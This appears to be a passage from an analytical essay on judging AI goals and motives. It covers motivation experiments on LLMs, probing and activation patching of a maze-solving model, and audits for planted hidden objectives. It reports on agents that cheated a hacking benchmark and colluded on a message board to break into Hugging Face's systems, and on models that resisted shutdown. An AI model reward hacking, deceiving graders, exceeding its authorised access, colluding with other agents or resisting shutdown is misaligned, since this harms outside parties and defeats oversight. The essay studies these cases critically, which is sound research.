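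Everitt and colleagues also changed the instructions for Gemini 2.0 Flash on the information-gathering task. The model performed better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, it performed well below its capability.

The method depends on models trying hard at the separate parts. If agent A had been careless in the skill tests, the evaluators might have put its limit at 60 bookings instead of 80, and its score would have risen from 0.5 to 0.75. An agent that consistently held back could therefore look fully committed. Everitt and colleagues argue that short tasks need less motivation than long ones, and that the drop in performance on the full task supports this. They also checked that the full task's longer text didn't explain the drop. A model could still fail because it doesn't see how the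 parts fit together, but in the logs, the models nearly always had the right approach.

A low score also doesn't show that a model lacks motivation in general. Developers may train models to keep their answers short and finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. Everitt and colleagues compare this to the way animals trade off a goal against saving energy. "Unwilling" here means only that the model has an ability and doesn't fully use it for its assigned goal. To find out whether the model was favoring brevity instead, a judge would have to test for that as a rival goal, for example by letting the model repeat measurements without writing more text.

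### Asking a model how motivated it is

Psychologists often measure people's motivation by asking them about it. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, used this method on five LLMs, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They wrote 1,305 tasks, from explaining code to counting to a billion, and asked each model to rate its motivation out of 100 before doing a task. In separate sessions, the models did the tasks and then rated how motivated they had been.

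The ratings were consistent: when a model rated the same tasks twice, the two sets had an average correlation of 0.88, out of a maximum of 1. Coding tasks tended to get high ratings and repetitive tasks low ones. One model's output described it as "highly motivated" to plan a holiday because the task was fun and creative.

Nahum and colleagues then compared the ratings with behaviour. Another LLM graded each answer for quality, effort and other features.

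| Compared with | Correlation with ratings before the task | Correlation with ratings after the task |
|---|---|---|
| Length of answer | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Effort, as graded | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Overall performance, as graded | 0.33 | 0.41 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Ratings made before the task share about 11% of their variation with overall performance, and ratings made after it share about 17%. Nahum and colleagues say that such correlations are similar to those found in people.

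The models also tended to choose the tasks they rated highly. Nahum and colleagues offered them 1,500 pairs of tasks and told them to pick one from each pair and do it, but stopped each model once it had chosen. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task about 12 points higher than the other, on average, in a separate session.

Some of this agreement could have arisen because the model saw its own answer when it rated its motivation after a task, and judged its motivation by how thorough the answer looked. The tasks also differed in difficulty. An LLM can't usefully count to a billion in one reply, so it would give a poor answer however motivated it was, and a low rating might just reflect that. Reported motivation would then correlate with performance even if every poor answer were due to inability.

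Nahum and colleagues partly avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and adding a sentence before it. Promising a $1,000 reward raised the ratings. Telling the model that the task was probably too difficult and that there was no point in trying hard lowered them. The discouraging sentences also led to shorter and worse answers. The encouraging sentences raised the ratings of every model but improved effort or performance in only some cases. The threat of losing money worked most consistently, and it had a stronger effect than the promise of a reward on every model except Llama 3.1.

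The different effects of encouragement and discouragement affect how the ratings should be interpreted. If a rating measured something that drives effort, raising the rating should usually raise effort, unless the model was already trying as hard as it could. Everitt and colleagues' results suggest that models often don't try as hard as they can. The discouraging sentence is also close to an instruction to do less, so a model could obey it without losing any motivation.

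### Reports from a system trained on human reports

Durt and colleagues' explanation of GPT-3's apparent anxiety could apply to these ratings too. Human text describes counting as tedious and describes people doing tedious jobs badly. A model could therefore give the same task a low rating and a careless answer because both are what usually comes next in human writing. The rating would then predict the model's behaviour without being about whatever produces it.

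One detail supports this explanation. Nahum and colleagues asked 162 people how motivated a typical person, or a typical AI system, would be to do 60 of the tasks. People expected humans, but not AI systems, to be keen to volunteer at an animal shelter. The LLMs reported high motivation to do so, even though they couldn't physically do the work. Over all 60 tasks, the LLMs' ratings correlated both with what people expected of humans (0.47) and with what they expected of AI systems (0.39), and the two sets of expectations were essentially unrelated. So the LLMs weren't simply copying human preferences, although text about AI assistants, or training to behave like one, could explain the correlation with expectations of AI systems.

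Schulz and Scheuber suggest a way to check whether text could explain a result. Before the experiment, the researcher asks other companies' models to predict what a person would report after reading the same material. If those models predict the result, the experiment can't distinguish a model that has the state being tested from one that just continues the text. Schulz and Scheuber tried this on a study in which GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read about traumatic events and fell after it read a relaxation exercise. Three models from other companies predicted the direction and size of both changes. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 had no state like anxiety, since a model with such a state might give the same answers. Schulz and Scheuber also reviewed 43 studies, and none of those on machines trained on text had ruled out text as the explanation.

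Nahum and colleagues claim only that LLMs behave as if they had motivation. On a shallow theory of desire, like the one Frankish defends, the link between ratings and choices is some evidence that they have it. But models that describe motivation as people do may still choose goals quite differently. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let five newer models and human participants choose their own goals in a learning task. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either found one solution and stuck with it or did surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model behaved much alike.

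A better test would separate what a model has read from what has happened to it. An experimenter could take two identical copies of an LLM and use rewards to train one to choose dull data entry over creative writing, without using any text that describes either task as enjoyable. If that copy chose data entry but still rated creative writing higher, its ratings would reflect human text. If its ratings changed along with its choices, they would reflect something about the copy itself. Schulz and Scheuber would add a control, a "told copy" that reads a description of the training but doesn't undergo it. If the told copy's ratings changed by the same amount, the experimenter couldn't rule out that a description was enough to produce the change.

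## Checking a goal against what happens inside the system

Suppose the agent that books blood tests keeps sending patients to a clinic that closed last month. The agent may not be trying to get patients tested, or it may have an old list and believe the clinic is still open, in which case the bookings are sensible but based on a false belief. A judge could tell these explanations apart by finding out whether the agent believes the clinic is open.

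Looking inside the system might also help when two goals lead to the same action. An agent whose goal is to get a patient tested and one whose goal is only to get an appointment on record may both book Tuesday at nine, but perhaps only the first keeps track of when the patient is free.

LLMs are easier to examine than brains in one respect. Anyone who has a model's weights can record everything that happens in it, then run it again with one part changed. Working out what the activity means is harder.

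### How a probe is trained

While an LLM processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, known as activations, for every chunk of text. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from them. An engineer who wanted to detect whether a patient takes warfarin could build one in four steps:

1. Run the LLM on 1,000 conversations, half of them with patients who take warfarin, and record the activations from one layer at the end of each patient's message.
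2. Label each recording "warfarin" or "no warfarin".
3. Adjust the probe until its answers match the labels. The LLM itself doesn't change.
4. Test the probe on conversations that played no part in its training.

The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get s = w·x + b, and converts s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Real probes read thousands of activations, but suppose there were only two, with trained weights of 2 and −1 and b = −1. Activations of (3, 1) would give s = 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, or a 98% probability of warfarin, while (0, 2) would give s = −3, or about 5%. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network, which can find patterns that a weighted sum would miss.

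A high probe score on new conversations shows that the activations carry information correlated with warfarin use. If the patients on warfarin were mostly older, the probe may have learned to detect age instead. A powerful probe may also infer an answer that the LLM never worked out itself. Even if the information is there, the LLM may not use it.

Probe scores can also be wrong. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) trained probes to predict from a small LLM's activations which of two replies a person had preferred. The first version of the paper reported accuracies of 84.5% for a linear probe and 95.2% for a nonlinear one. When Kirin measured the same probes again on the same model and data, their accuracies fell to about 61% and 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Even the original scores would only have shown how well the probes predicted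 people's preferences, which are different from any goals the model has.

### An LLM in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues combined probes with behavioural tests to study GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small LLM from OpenAI. They gave the model a grid typed out in symbols for walls, open squares, its own position and the goal, and told it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model chose one move at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from completely open to maze-like.

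The model did worse on harder grids. On the smallest grids, 97.3% of its moves were the best available, compared with 78.7% on the largest. It made no mistakes when there were no inner walls, but in the most maze-like grids a third of its moves were wrong.

To check whether the model had a simpler tendency, such as favouring one direction, the researchers mirrored each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, flipped it along its diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference. An agent that had only learned to head right, as the CoinRun agent may have done, would have failed on the mirrored grids.

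The results were less clear when a grid contained a key. In one set of grids, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In a third set, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one passed over a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grids without a key (71.4% against 75.5%), but with about 100 runs of each kind, that gap could easily be due to chance.

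Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with its instructions. Alternatively, the model may have wrongly expected to need a key, since the instructions for all three sets explained how keys work and stressed that it must pick one up before it can open a door. The detour could therefore come from a second goal, a false belief or a habit. We can't tell which from behaviour alone, and the researchers' probes had no category for keys.

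### Reading the model's map

The researchers trained probes to find out how the model represented the grid. They recorded activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model began to reason, and gave the probe these activations together with the coordinates of one square. The probe then classified the square as the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Repeating this for every square produced a map.

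A nonlinear probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. On grids 11 squares wide it reached 75.7%, whereas a linear probe reached only 39.1%, so the information doesn't seem to be stored in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The nonlinear probe usually marked the true goal square, but it also marked several neighbouring squares as the goal. When the researchers took only the most likely square, it was on average less than two steps from the goal, even on the largest grids.

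Arghal and colleagues then compared the model's moves with the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were correct on the decoded map. They conclude that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The booking agent with the old list of clinics would be a similar case.

This conclusion needs some caution, because the comparison can also be reversed. On the largest grids, about 21 of every 100 moves were wrong on the real grid, and about 13 of those 21 were right on the map. About the same share of moves were wrong on the map, and again about 13 of those 21 were right on the real grid. Averaged over all grid sizes, the model's moves fitted the real grid better (about 87%) than the map (82.5%). If the map showed what the model believed, we would expect the moves to fit the map better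 than the real grid.

The researchers attribute the result to having reduced a blurred map to one position for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed 3, 5 or 10 candidate positions instead, the map fitted the moves better than the real grid did. But the more positions we allow, the more moves count as right for at least one of them. A fairer check would be to displace the goal at random by the same distance and see how many wrong moves the resulting map explains.

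Information about upcoming moves was also readable. The researchers trained another probe to predict the model's next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't base later predictions on earlier ones. After the model had reasoned, the best probe got the first move right 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% before reasoning and 25% for guessing. Before reasoning, it got the first five moves all right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. But guessing is a low standard here because routes often run straight for several squares, so a probe that could read only the first direction would sometimes get the next few moves right by repeating it.

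Reasoning made the model's next move easier to decode but reduced the accuracy of the decoded map from 75% to 60%. Perhaps the model no longer needs the whole map once it has selected its next move.

### Changing the activity

To show that a model uses some information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Arghal and colleagues did this with activation patching. They took pairs of grids that differed only in the position of the goal or the agent, so that the correct move differed too. They ran the model on both grids, copied activations from one run into the other, and checked whether the model switched to the other grid's move.

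Copying the activations of a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, which covered three layers and several places in the text, including those the probes had read. Copying every layer at once did change the move when it was done at the grid's symbols or just before the answer. The result at the grid's symbols is less informative, because replacing all the activity there is almost the same as showing the model a different grid. The probes can therefore read the map, but the experiment didn't show that the model uses what they read to choose its move. The information may be spread over many layers, as the researchers suspect, or the probes may have found a by-product.

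An earlier experiment, described in Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), had a clearer result. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and could use probes to read from its activations whether a given square held a black or a white piece. When they altered the activations so that a probe read "white" instead of "black", the network made moves that suited a board with a white piece on that square.

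### From beliefs to desires

Even in the Othello case, the probe detected something like a belief, and the same is true of the maze. The maze probe detects where the goal square is, just as it detects where the walls are, but it doesn't show that the model wants to reach that square.

Chalmers's paper is about this gap. A propositional attitude is a state such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case, and propositional interpretability is the project of reading such states from a system's internal mechanisms. He argues that knowing which concepts are active isn't enough. If "patient" and "bleeding" are both active in a health service's model, it might believe that a patient is bleeding, suppose it for the sake of argument, or have it as a goal. Chalmers proposes as a long-term aim what he calls thought logging, a program that lists a system's attitudes as they occur.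 For the booking agent, a log might read:

- Goal: the patient has a blood test by Friday.
- Judgement, 90% confident: the clinic is open on Tuesday.
- Goal: book Tuesday at nine.

With a reliable log like this, a judge could see immediately whether a mistaken belief caused a bad booking. Chalmers thinks building such a log will take decades, and he names several obstacles.

Most philosophical theories explain a state's content by information (what the state varies with) or by use (what the state makes the system do), and probably both matter. Probes rely on information. They also need labels, so whoever trains one must already know the right answers, which is easy for an Othello board but much harder for a hospital. Because each proposition normally needs its own probe, probes can't reveal a belief that nobody thought to look for.

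Goals are even harder to probe for than beliefs. An engineer can label recordings by whether the patient takes warfarin, but would already need to know the model's goals to label them by whether it wants her to be safe. Chalmers therefore says it isn't obvious how to extend probing from beliefs to goals.

Other methods have different weaknesses. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into millions of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It needs no labels, and in one of Anthropic's models it found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. But it mostly finds concepts, and even a feature that looks like a motive may not be one. For example, the same model had a feature that was active when the model flattered people, but Chalmers points out that someone can be a flatterer without having flattery as a goal, or even having the concept. A model's written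 reasoning is in whole sentences, some of which state goals, but it is often an inaccurate or incomplete account of why the model gave its answer.

Beliefs may also be too patchy to log. Researchers edited one LLM so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it didn't name the Eiffel Tower when asked to complete "Rome has a tower called". It is unclear whether that counts as believing that the tower is in Rome.

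Chalmers defines attitudes broadly, and thought logging needs only goals in this wide sense. Someone who thinks that only minds can want things may still accept that a thermostat aims at a temperature. The broad definition therefore avoids one objection and makes the project easier to start, but Haugeland couldn't tell from a log of such goals whether anything mattered to the system.

### Probing for preferences

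Two papers from 2026 try to go beyond beliefs. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) solves the labelling problem by using the model's choices. The researchers fitted values to LLMs' choices between tasks, much as Mazeika and colleagues had done, and trained a linear probe to predict those values from the activations. The probe gave harmful tasks lower values than harmless ones, but this reversed when the model played an evil character. A probe trained on the model's usual assistant character also predicted other characters' preferences. So the model seems to represent how good a task is for whichever character it is playing, which leaves open whether the model has preferences of its own. Because the labels came from behaviour, any doubt about what the choices reveal also applies to the probe.

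In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) started from the internal state, artificially adding a pattern of activity associated with good or bad states while a model was in one of two otherwise meaningless "zones". They then switched the pattern off and let the model choose a zone. In seven models from five families, the choice depended on the pattern, and adding the pattern more strongly had a larger effect. The effect was almost absent in a model that had only learned to continue text, and it appeared during later training on preferred and rejected answers. A model that could adjust its own activity regularly removed a bad state but didn't tend to give itself a good one.

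Unlike the maze study, this gives evidence that the model uses these states. It doesn't show which states guide a model's ordinary choices, because the researchers put these states there. Berg and Kaiser also leave open whether the model experiences anything.

### Finding an objective that someone planted

In a 2025 audit, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether people could discover a model's goal without being told what it was. They trained an LLM to earn high scores in ways its trainers hadn't intended, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model identified the objective. One method was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because it may reveal there what it has learned to hide when writing as the assistant.

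People can't repeat such a game once they know the answer, so Anthropic, the company behind the audit, built AI agents to play it. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the objective 13% of the time and often failed because it stuck to an early guess. When many agents pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Tools for reading activations and searching the training data were essential. In one run, an agent suspected from the activations that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to the model.

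Looking inside the models was less useful in a larger follow-up. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in 56 models and trained the models not to confess to them. One behaviour was steering conversations so that users became emotionally attached. An auditing agent made ten guesses about each model's planted behaviour and succeeded if any guess was right.

| Auditing agent's tools | Success rate |
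|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Sheshadri and colleagues tried five tools for examining or altering a model's activations. On the models that were easiest to audit, the average success rate was 46.9% with these tools and 40.2% with chat only. On the models trained most thoroughly not to confess, the tools slightly reduced success on average. Sometimes a tool produced good evidence but the auditing agent failed to see what it meant. Altering activations to make the models more honest made the audits worse, because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

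Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report a blind test that relied on behaviour. The test included two harmless models and three saboteurs that had not been trained to hide. A person working with an automated auditor classified all five correctly, while the automated auditor alone identified only one of the saboteurs.

A planted objective is an easier case than an unknown one. Whoever planted it can describe it in a sentence, so a correct guess is easy to recognise. Sheshadri and colleagues add that planting a behaviour through narrow training alters only a small part of a model's activity and may leave clearer traces than a goal that developed gradually during ordinary training. When a team fails to find a planted objective, the organisers know the team missed it, but auditors learn less from finding nothing in an ordinary model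 because there may have been nothing to find.

### What shallow and deep theorists would conclude

A shallow theorist, who treats goals as patterns in behaviour, can conclude without the probes that GPT-OSS-20B had the goal of reaching the marked square, because the model usually took the best route and still did so when the grid was rotated. The theorist might need to add a second, weaker goal to explain its detours for useless keys. Activations matter to this theorist only when they improve predictions, and the decoded map hardly does, since the real grid predicts the moves better. The audits are more useful, because an agent that noticed signs of bottled water in the activations could use them to choose its next question, and the model's replies then counted as evidence of the pattern.

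A deep theorist looks for a state that represents an outcome and helps to bring it about. In the maze, the goal's position was readable, but nobody identified a state that moved the model towards it. The theorist can still allow that the model had a goal, because a state spread over many layers could be a cause. Berg and Kaiser come closer to meeting the theorist's standard, since changing a state changed what the models chose. But a state that makes one zone more attractive than another might not represent any particular outcome.

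Some agents might satisfy a deep theorist more easily because they keep their plans in writing. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) suggests that when an agent stores its memories as sentences, having a sentence in that store is the best candidate for having the corresponding belief. One such agent started with a written goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. If the booking agent's notes include "get this patient tested by Friday", a judge can read the goal without a probe, then delete the line to see whether the agent stops. If it keeps booking tests, something other than the note is causing it to continue.

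## Judging motives when an AI agent does what it was not asked to do

Suppose a hospital discovers that the AI agent that books its blood tests has been reading a clinic's private staff records. The agent may have been looking for a free appointment, or trying to find out how the clinic rates its bookings. In a controlled test, an experimenter would have arranged for these goals to lead to different actions, but nobody did so here. Investigators have only a log of what the agent did, any messages it sent and the reasoning it wrote. From these, they have to infer its beliefs and desires together.

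### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each had to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting one specified flaw in a program, and the instructions said that any other method would fail. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible, and many of the agents given those tasks found an unauthorised message board where agents were exchanging ideas. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

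OpenAI invited two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

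Early coverage, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, described the break-in as an attempt to steal solutions to the test. METR concluded instead that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". The same action could serve either purpose. For example, an agent that looked for records of earlier ExploitGym runs might have wanted to copy a solution or to learn how the scorer had treated one.

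The best evidence for METR's reading comes from a mistake the agents made. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every task, which let them work out the correct flag without doing the hacking. An agent that wanted only the right answer could have submitted the flag and stopped. But these agents had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate. OpenAI wasn't running any such check, so the flag alone would have been enough.

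ChatGPT's error about Balzac's wedding was informative in the same way, because a false belief leads to behaviour that the facts alone wouldn't predict. The agents' belief was also sensible. In the LessWrong discussion of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a reader points out that ExploitGym's published code does penalise answers obtained by an unintended route.

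Many agents were also confident that their task was impossible, and an impossible task has no solution to steal. Figures from OpenAI's technical report support this. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task may still have a solution, but these agents had less reason than most to expect to find one.

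### What the agents wrote about their reasons

The investigators also had an AI model label why 100 agents joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several labels.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
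| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to hack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The labels add up to 367, so the average agent was given nearly four reasons, and the first two rows barely separate the rival motives. The model then chose one main motive for each agent. It chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. If a quarter of those 60 agents actually wanted solutions, the two motives would tie at about 45. METR says the investigators didn't have time to check the labels in detail and that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The agents' persistence after they had the flag is therefore better evidence than the count.

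Some agents may not have had a precise motive. One of the main coordinators wrote that even if every earlier run had failed, the logs might contain something new. METR found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and only hoped to find something worth sharing.

Wanting to pass the test does not explain everything either. Some agents took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs but would give the others information about the scorer. One agent proposed such an experiment but withdrew because it judged that the risk to its own task outweighed the small benefit to the others. Another, which still had a very large budget for further work, hesitated, then agreed after writing that the value of its own run might already be close to zero.

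METR describes this as altruism towards "peers", but there are other explanations. Some of the volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the flag, so they had little to lose. Agents may also have treated requests from the board as instructions. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents, which could produce a habit of cooperating whether or not an agent cares about the others' success. METR could not investigate how the training had contributed because this was outside the agreed scope.

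### OpenAI's explanation

According to OpenAI, the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". OpenAI calls this reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the designers didn't intend. OpenAI and METR agree that the agents were trying to get a passing score and tried to deceive the automated grader, but disagree about what the agents mainly hoped to find at Hugging Face.

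To explain how the tendency arose, OpenAI reviewed training runs that had contributed to the main model and found that cheating had increased as training went on. In one case, an agent copied a hidden reference answer and received a reward, which strengthened the behaviour. Agents were also more likely to join the message board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

This explanation is compatible with METR's, because a reward history can explain why an agent has a goal. A reward history can also explain a habit, and a devaluation test could help separate the two. An experimenter could truthfully tell a copy of the main model that nobody would check how it had obtained the flag. If the copy submitted the flag and left Hugging Face alone, that would support METR's reading. If it kept looking for a way into Hugging Face, habit or some other goal would become more plausible.

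The investigators couldn't do this because about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated after the incident, and METR had no access to it. Readers on LessWrong complained about this and about the investigation's narrow scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at July 7 to 13. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

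A commenter on a Planned Obsolescence blog post by another of the investigators offers a simpler account, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that communicating or hiding information helped it do so. This is close to what both reports describe, but "complete its task" is ambiguous. The assigned task was to exploit a particular flaw, and the agents gave up on that while still pursuing the score.

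### How far to trust written reasoning

METR relied heavily on the reasoning the agents wrote before they acted, which is especially useful for ruling out innocent misunderstandings. An agent might break into a company because it believes it has permission, but one of these agents wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another admitted that the attack was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) had similarly concluded from other models' reasoning that those models knew their cheating went against users' intentions and cheated anyway.

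Such admissions are worth taking seriously because they come before the action, so an investigator can check whether the action follows. These agents also had little incentive to write flattering reasoning. METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their reasoning, and that the agents seemed to assume the scorer wouldn't read it.

Written reasoning can still leave out what influenced a model. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 25% of the time. In another 2025 study, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but often stopped writing about it.

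METR found very few signs that agents wanted to hide their actions from people, as opposed to automated checks. The clearest exceptions were agents that described their harmful submissions to Hugging Face in harmless-sounding terms. The scarcity of such signs is weaker evidence than the admissions, because an agent might hide something without writing that it intends to.

Investigators can also misread the reasoning. Most transcripts were far too long for people to read, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although other copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. Its analyses tended to adopt the point of view of the agent in the transcript, and one failed to make clear that a misleading description was deceptive. Agents had also falsified parts of the records in about 7% of the transcripts, although the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious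 tests.

The report includes only a selection of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited METR to thirty verbatim extracts, and the rest are paraphrases. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it discovered the message board. A LessWrong reader asked how typical such language was. One of the report's authors replied that excitement seemed common, but that the investigators had mostly looked at moments when agents made a breakthrough and hadn't studied emotional language systematically.

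### Models that kept working after a shutdown warning

A dispute in 2025 shows what an investigator can learn when the model is still available. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, the models received a message that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. Some models interfered with the shutdown and went on working. OpenAI's o3 did this in 7 of 100 runs despite an instruction to allow itself to be shut down.

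The models' first instruction was to finish the problems, and they couldn't do that if the computer shut down. A model with no interest in its own survival might have resisted the shutdown because it gave that instruction priority, although many people took the resistance as a sign of self-preservation.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested this in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and found that it treated finishing the problems as its main goal. When they reworded the instructions to say that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini stopped resisting, and so did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. When they removed the conflict and asked the models only to shut themselves down, the models always did.

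This is good evidence that conflicting instructions caused most of the resistance in these models, but it doesn't rule out a weak tendency towards self-preservation that a clear instruction overrides.

Palisade tested more models and published further results later in 2025. Clearer instructions generally reduced resistance to shutdown, but Grok 4 and o3 still sometimes resisted in the revised experiment. Models also resisted more when Palisade told them they would never run again after the shutdown. They were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it appeared in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions. That is surprising if the models were only ranking instructions by authority, because developers generally train models to give the system prompt priority.

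The sentence about never running again makes the situation resemble a familiar science-fiction plot, so it is a less direct test of self-preservation than it looks. As a control, researchers could tell the model that the shutdown would permanently delete something else, such as the user's files. If resistance rose just as much, the model might be reacting to any irreversible loss.

Several of the Hugging Face agents accepted experiments that could end their runs, which is some evidence against a strong general drive to keep running. But they were different models, and many of the agents that volunteered thought they had already failed.

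OpenAI later changed the instructions in the Hugging Face case too, in a new evaluation based on the incident. It found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the system prompt and surrounding software of OpenAI's public products. Instructions to stay within bounds may matter a great deal, but OpenAI changed the software as well as the wording, so the result doesn't show how much the wording contributed.

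### Seeing intentions in triangles

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film in which two triangles and a circle moved around a box. Nearly everyone described a story, with a bully, a chase and an escape. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) connect this with a theory that people detect agents too readily. Mistaking a windblown bush for a predator does little harm, but missing a real predator can be fatal, so evolution may have favoured false alarms.

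Language adds to the effect. Users credited even ELIZA, a simple chatbot, with understanding and empathy. Freire and colleagues call our response to fluent text "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. They say ordinary grammar encourages this response, since the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" puts ChatGPT in the role of a speaker.

These findings show that a strong impression of intention is poor evidence that the intention exists, but the impression may still be correct. We also see intentions in other people, and we are usually right. Freire and colleagues accept that some psychological descriptions of AI systems may be justified, and recommend judging each capacity separately.

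### The lesson of the signing apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, compares research on AI motives with the attempts of several teams in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. In the best-known anecdote, a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird". She may have invented a name for the swan, or she may have noticed some water and then a bird. Herbert Terrace, who had trained a chimpanzee called Nim, reviewed his films and found that many of Nim's signs imitated his teachers or responded to their cues.

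Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in research on AI "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want. Researchers rely too much on anecdotes, often lack control conditions, and describe behaviour in terms that assume humanlike motives. They also lack a clear theory of what would count as scheming. Summerfield and colleagues leave open the possibility that AI systems can scheme, and they want the research to continue with better methods.

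Their criticism applies well to the first reports of shutdown resistance, which became much less alarming once someone reworded the instructions. It applies only partly to METR's report. The investigators quote many striking anecdotes and had no control for comparison, but they searched the whole set of transcripts for several kinds of behaviour. They also looked for cases that didn't fit, including an agent that refused to join the attack because the attack was malicious.

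One reply to Summerfield and colleagues is that a single incident can be important. The break-in is enough to show that AI agents can do such a thing without anyone telling them to, but it does not establish their motives.

Another reply is that AI systems are much easier to test than apes. Nobody could show Washoe the same swan a hundred times with one detail changed, but within months of the shutdown experiment, other researchers reran it with new instructions. This strengthens the case for demanding controls, at least when a developer keeps the model available.

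Observers also risk attributing too little. The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for the refusal to see humanlike traits in animals that have them. Even in tests that prevented the experimenters from giving cues, the bonobo Kanzi responded correctly to about 72% of 660 spoken requests, many of them unusual. That shows comprehension, although it doesn't show that he could produce sentences.

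Cappelen and Dever similarly argue that people soon lose the impression that ELIZA understands when they talk to it, but keep that impression when they talk to an LLM. Freire and colleagues answer that LLMs can become less accurate in long conversations, and that better performance might only make the illusion of understanding more convincing.

The most practical reply is that developers need some account of motives to decide what to fix. If the Hugging Face agents were mainly trying to satisfy a scorer, removing impossible tasks and explaining the scoring should help. If they were mainly trying to help each other, the channel between them matters more. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of serious incidents to ask which "motives" were responsible and how training produced them. A claim about motives is useful here insofar as it predicts which change will work, a prediction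 developers can then test.

### A checklist for reports of machine motives

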